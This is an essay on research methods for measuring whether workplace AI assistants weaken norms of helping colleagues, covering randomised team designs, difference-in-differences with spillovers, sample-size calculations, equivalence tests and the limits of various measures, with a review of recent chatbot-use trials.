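Suppose an insurance company is about to give its claims staff an AI assistant. At present, someone who gets stuck asks a colleague, who usually stops work to help. Once most questions go to the assistant, colleagues might tell someone who still asks them that she should have tried the assistant first, and the custom of helping could fade.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) concludes that using language models for work makes people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. Each participant read ten descriptions of work situations, eight with AI in use and two without, so the study measured only intentions in imagined situations. Asking less often also might not mean that the norm has changed, since someone whose AI assistant has already answered her question may still help colleagues gladly and expect them to help her. Finding out whether the norm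 itself has changed would require following real teams.

### What to record, and when

Researchers have to take the first measurements before anyone has the assistant. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment with two tasks, first measured beliefs after the first task. By then the treatment group scored lower on beliefs about AI than the control group (*d* = 0.34). When beliefs changed during the second task, nobody could tell how much of the change came from the training and how much was recovery from a frustrating start.

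Some teams, preferably chosen at random, must also go without the assistant for a while. The company should then record how staff treat people who don't have it, such as a new colleague in another department. It should ask staff how many of their colleagues would stop to help (an empirical expectation) and how many think one ought to (a normative expectation). Finally, it should take the assistant away from some teams. If people there immediately go back to asking for help and giving it, the assistant had only removed the occasions for help.

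Companies rarely allow that last step. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at Alibaba with 5,940 new customer service workers. The trial had a four-week baseline without the assistant, then four weeks of random assignment, but the company gave the assistant to everyone the day after it ended.

Breakdowns can provide some of the missing evidence. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers, some of whom had an assistant that suggested replies. When software failures cut off the suggestions, these workers still finished chats faster than they had before they got the assistant, and the benefit grew with the time they had spent using it. The estimates are noisy because failures were rare. At the insurance company, a breakdown would show whether people turn to each other again, but a lost custom might not recover in a few hours,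 and everyone would know that the assistant was coming back.

### Randomising whole teams

The company could give the assistant to individuals chosen at random, as Microsoft and 66 large firms did with Copilot. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, report that regular users among the 7,137 workers spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, while their time in meetings did not change significantly. The median participant had only one close coworker with access, about 12 per cent of the team. This much access is enough to change how a person works alone, but it gives teammates little reason to expect anything new of each other. If a norm did change, it would change for both users and non-users in the same team, so comparing them would miss it.

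It is therefore better to assign the assistant to whole teams at random. This design assumes that teams with the assistant don't affect teams without it. Suppose colleagues answer 80 per cent of requests for help when nobody has the assistant, and 70 per cent in teams that get it. If people in the other teams pick up habits from these teams, their rate might fall to 76 per cent, and the comparison would show a drop of 6 percentage points instead of 10.

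Contact can also exaggerate the effect. Workers who get no help in their own team may take their questions to a team without the assistant. If that team responds by helping more, and its rate rises to 83 per cent, the drop appears to be 13 points. Assigning whole offices at random would reduce contact but leave fewer units to compare.

### Comparing early and late adopters

If the company won't assign the assistant to teams at random but introduces it gradually, researchers can use difference in differences, which compares the change in teams that get the assistant early with the change over the same period in teams still waiting for it. Suppose the share of requests answered falls from 80 to 70 per cent in the early teams and from 78 to 75 per cent in the waiting teams. The early teams fell by 10 percentage points and the waiting teams by 3, so the estimated effect of the assistant is a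 fall of 7 points.

This assumes that without the assistant, the early teams would also have lost 3 points. The comparison removes the effect of a flood of claims after a storm, because that affects every team, but not the effect of a bad new manager in the early teams. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, managers chose who got the assistant first. Workers who later received it were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 among those who never received it. The method removes a constant gap like this, but not a difference in how fast the two groups were already improving.

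The adoption dates must also be accurate. *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) examines the bias that arises when they are wrong or when people change their behaviour before adoption. Claims staff who already use ChatGPT on their phones should be counted as early adopters, whatever the company's records show. Researchers should also avoid using early adopters as the comparison group when the late teams get the assistant, because if helping is still declining in the early teams, the effect on the late ones will look too small.

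For the problem of contact, Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, divides the total effect into two parts. Using the figures from the first example, and supposing that the teams with the assistant also have contact with each other:

| Team | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| No assistant, no contact with teams that have it | 80% |
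| No assistant, but contact | 76% |
| Assistant and contact | 70% |

The total effect is 10 points, of which 6 come from a team's own use of the assistant and 4 from contact. The 4 points would most interest someone studying norms, because they measure the effect on people who never used the assistant.

Estimating them requires some teams with no contact. Tagawa's example is the spread of community health centres in the United States, where the comparison counties had no centre within 75 miles. The insurance company could count two teams as in contact if they exchanged emails before the assistant arrived. It would have to settle this definition before looking at the results, and a poor definition would bias them.

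Standard versions of the method also assume that a team keeps the assistant after receiving it, as *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (2025) explains. The withdrawal stage therefore needs a separate comparison between teams that lose the assistant and teams that keep it.

### Encouraging people to use it

If everybody already has access, the company can still invite randomly chosen staff to a training session. Suppose 60 per cent of invited staff become regular users, compared with 40 per cent of the others, and the share of requests they answer is 1 percentage point lower. The invitation turned a fifth of the invited staff into regular users, so the estimated effect on those people is a drop of 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 percentage points.

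The division is valid only if the invitation affects helping solely through use of the assistant. *Causal Inference with Noncompliance and Unknown Interference* (2021) formally states this assumption, called the exclusion restriction. A session at which colleagues get to know each other might make them more helpful whether or not they use the assistant afterwards, which would violate the assumption.

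Dillon and colleagues used the same arithmetic. Being assigned a licence saved workers an average of 1.3 hours of email a week. Dividing that by the increase in regular use, which must have been about 36 percentage points, gives the 3.6 hours. But they counted people as regular users only if they used Copilot in at least half the weeks. People who used it less often may have saved time too, and the calculation attributes that time to the regular users, so 3.6 hours may be too high.

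Contact between invited and uninvited workers can distort the comparison in two ways, according to *Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Network Interference and Noncompliance* (2020). An invited worker may persuade an uninvited one to try the assistant, and her own use of it may change how she treats him even if he never tries it. In the extreme case, the whole team abandons the custom of helping, so invited and uninvited staff change equally and the estimated effect is zero.

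One solution is to invite a fifth of the staff in some teams and four fifths in others, then compare the uninvited people across teams. The analysis is harder when people can ignore the invitation. *Peer Encouragement Designs in Causal Inference with Partial Interference* (Kang and Imbens, 2016) proposes a design with personalised encouragement for networks in which researchers can't make anyone take part.

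### How many teams it takes

For two equal groups of unrelated people, the number needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*², or about 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 is for the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 is for 80 per cent power, so the study would detect a real effect of size *d* four times out of five. For *d* = 0.24, the effect that working with a supposed AI had on ratings of a stranger's caption, *n* is about 270.

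People in a team resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information than an unrelated person would. A study that samples teams of *m* people whose answers have a correlation of ρ needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many people as one that samples individuals independently. For teams of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, it needs 1.98 times as many.

| Effect | Unrelated people per group | Teams of 50, correlation 0.02 | Teams of 50, correlation 0.2 |
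|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.24 | 270 | 540 people, 11 teams | 2,940 people, 59 teams |
| *d* = 0.05 | 6,300 | 12,400 people, about 250 teams | 67,800 people, about 1,360 teams |

The smaller effect is probably the more realistic target. The caption experiment measured people minutes after a conversation, while the company wants to know how people behave months later, towards others who may never have used the assistant. The higher correlation may also be more accurate for questions about norms. Teammates who share a norm should give similar answers about it, so each additional answer from a team adds less information when the norm is more firmly shared.

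Bigger teams help only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.02 within teams, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes at least 126 teams in each group, however large the teams are. Adjusting for a baseline helps more, cutting the number of teams needed by about half if answers before and after correlate at 0.7 for both individuals and team averages.

Even so, few employers are big enough. Dillon and colleagues had about 3,570 workers in each group. If those workers had been unrelated and measured only once, the trial could have reliably detected effects of 0.07 or more.

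### Supporting a finding of no effect

If the company studies 270 unrelated people in each group and finds no difference, the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.14. The result is not significant, but the true effect could still be nearly three times as large as 0.05. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* estimates that its comparison of productivity had only a 35 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one observed, so a study like it would usually miss a real effect of that size.

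An equivalence test presumes that there is an effect large enough to matter unless the data rule it out. The company first decides on the smallest effect that would matter to it, say 0.05. It then tests whether it can reject effects of 0.05 or more in both directions, which amounts to checking that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. If the true effect is zero, the company needs about 6,850 unrelated people in each group, or 270 teams of 50, for an 80 per cent chance of passing. A very large study could find a statistically significant effect and still pass, which would mean that the effect is real but too small to matter.

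The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the limit chosen. Mutzner and colleagues set the limit for the effect of an AI label at 5 tokens, or about 0.24 standard deviations, so a label effect almost as large as the caption effect could in principle have counted as equivalent to none. Their interval was narrower than the limit and ruled out reductions of more than about 0.18 standard deviations. They had planned to base the sample size on the effect in a pilot study, but that effect was close to zero and would have required an unrealistically large sample. Basing the sample size on the smallest effect that matters avoids this problem.

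*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a more informative null result. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to chatbots steered either to seek a relationship with them or to avoid one. The difference in social health, a score based on loneliness and social ties, was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This interval rules out a difference larger than 0.1 standard deviations, but not one of 0.05.

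### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness ratings | What people think others approve of | Whether anybody acts on it |
| Games for real money | Willingness to give something up for another person | Everyday habits, and conduct when no researcher is involved |
| Lost-wallet tests | Honesty among people who don't know they are in a study | What the finder believes, and often who the finder was |
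| Emails, chats and recordings | Tone and wording over months or years | Motives, and whether a person wrote the words |
| Complaints and crashes | Harm serious enough for a report | Breaches that do no harm or that nobody reports |

Ratings in the style of Krupka and Weber come closest to the definition of a norm, but they need large samples. Niszczota and Antoniou wanted to detect an effect of 0.20, for which the formula gives about 390 people per group. They needed 550 because they tested 11 ways of dividing the money and had to correct for multiple tests. The results also depend on whose answers the raters are paid to match. If claims staff earn a bonus for matching the most common answer in the whole company, their ratings won't show that one team has developed different norms.

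Asking about expectations may also change them. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) reports that prompting language models in simulated societies to state their expectations changed how they coordinated. People may react differently, but the company could check whether the survey affects them by leaving some teams out of the first round.

In a lost-wallet test, researchers leave wallets containing the owner's contact details and count how many are returned. A company could do the same in its offices with envelopes containing a gift voucher and a colleague's name. To detect a fall in returns from 60 to 55 per cent, it would need about 1,530 envelopes in each group, and staff would surely notice long before it had dropped that many, so the method is better suited to comparing cities than offices.

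Text records are plentiful, but they are harder to interpret when an AI assistant has suggested some of the wording. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, workers followed 38 per cent of the assistant's suggestions on average, so a friendlier message may have reflected the suggestions rather than a change in the worker. The tone of workers' messages was also so positive from the start that it could hardly improve.

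The customers' messages are better evidence, because customers wrote without an assistant. Their tone improved by half a standard deviation, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter. It's more likely that customers had less to be angry about than that they had come to think support staff deserve courtesy. Their answers to a satisfaction survey barely changed, so a researcher with only the survey would have missed the improvement in tone.

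Both rises and falls in complaints are hard to interpret. Complaints fall when people behave better, but also when people stop expecting better behavior. A rise in complaints about unhelpful colleagues could mean that the norm of helping is still strong enough for people to resent a breach. Crash records are also incomplete, since they omit drivers who cut in front of a self-driving car without causing a crash.

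### Distorted answers

Staff who know that the study is about AI and helpfulness may try to appear helpful, or give the answer they think the researchers want. This is called a demand effect, and some questions make it more likely. For example, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how much a chatbot, or a word game, had helped or harmed their relationships, so participants had to guess what their relationships would have been like without it.

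A choice that takes time or effort is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire. At the end of their trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The 44 per cent who did so had also reported more sadness about ending their conversations (65.6 on a 100-point scale, compared with 35.9 among the others), which makes the questionnaire answers more believable. The insurance company could have someone with no visible link to the study ask for volunteers to train a new colleague, and record who volunteers.

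Deception lets experimenters show participants exactly the same behaviour from a supposed person and a supposed bot, but participants have learned to suspect deception. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, 18.6 per cent doubted that their group was as described, though excluding them did not change the main findings. Researchers could instead say truthfully that some partners may be bots without saying which. This can also affect behaviour, since Atella-Suri and Kube's participants contributed less when they merely knew that others might be using AI.

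People may now have a chatbot fill in the survey. If it wrote a fifth of the answers in both groups, and the treatment had no effect on those, a true effect of 0.24 would be measured as about 0.19, and the study would need about 430 people per group instead of 270. At the insurance company the bias could be worse, because staff with the assistant can use it for the survey while the others can't. The two groups might then differ only because one contains more machine-written answers. Paying people to guess the most common answer, as the rating method does, gives them another reason to ask a chatbot. Gu and colleagues also mention that participants may change their answers because they expect AI to be involved, even when it isn't. Spoken interviews and observed conduct avoid part of the problem.

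### Products that keep changing

Researchers usually hold the agent constant during a trial, while companies keep updating the agents they deploy. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments on affirming chatbots between January and April 2026, using a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. People may respond differently to affirmation from a newer model.

Kirk and colleagues adjusted the inner workings of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, from cold and formal (−1) to intensely relationship-seeking (+1). In their trial, most signs of users' attachment peaked at moderate settings, around 0.5. They then scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same trait, and the median model from 2025 corresponded to a setting of 0.28. Researchers can place a new product on the curve in the same way, without repeating the trial. But the curve covers only one trait, and the same warmth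 may affect people differently when it comes from a much more capable model.

More simply, the insurance company can record which version each team is using and give every major update to a randomly chosen half of the teams first, which makes each update a small experiment.

### Trials of chatbot use

Several trials from 2025 and 2026 followed people for weeks, and together they have many features of a good study. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group with no chatbot, and 84 per cent of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions. However, the group without a chatbot answered surveys only at the start and the end, so it offers no comparison for outcomes measured in between, such as satisfaction with social life.

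Guingrich and Graziano contacted participants again four weeks after the trial, but only to see how much they were still using the chatbot or playing the control group's word games. Kirk and colleagues compared a month of conversations with a single conversation, but did not randomly assign people to the two.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial in which heavier users socialised less with other people. As Gu and colleagues point out, the trial had no group without AI, so lonely people may simply have used the chatbot more. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), apparently based on the same trial, is closer to the insurance company's question. Participants said before and after the 28 days whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. The researchers conclude that the chatbot shifted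 these preferences even among people who had not chosen to use it for support.

Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, of whom 108 had given up chatbots. The researchers used a statistical correction for the missing 63 per cent, which depends on assumptions about why people dropped out. The users had also chosen how much to chat.

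These trials mainly measured what users felt, preferred or did. To detect a change in a norm, researchers would also have to question the people around those users. For example, a friend who doesn't use the app could say whether she now expects shorter conversations or less sympathy, and whether she thinks that is acceptable.

### Access to usage data

Gu and colleagues propose studies that link how much, where and in what style people use AI to how they write to and cooperate with others. Such studies need records of both, and companies control most of those records. Dillon and colleagues used Microsoft's records, which covered when people read emails and attended meetings but not what they wrote or said. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could read the conversations because a company that sold the assistant worked with them. But they had no information on the control group in a randomised pilot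 of about 50 workers, so they had to compare the treated workers with everyone else who lacked the assistant.

No one seems to run a regular survey of what people expect of each other as agents spread. Such a survey could start without any company's data. An employer, a city or a school that has not yet introduced an agent could ask its people the same few questions about both kinds of expectation every year, and repeat a behavioural test alongside them. It could add usage records later if a company agreed to share them, but it can collect a baseline only before it introduces the agent.
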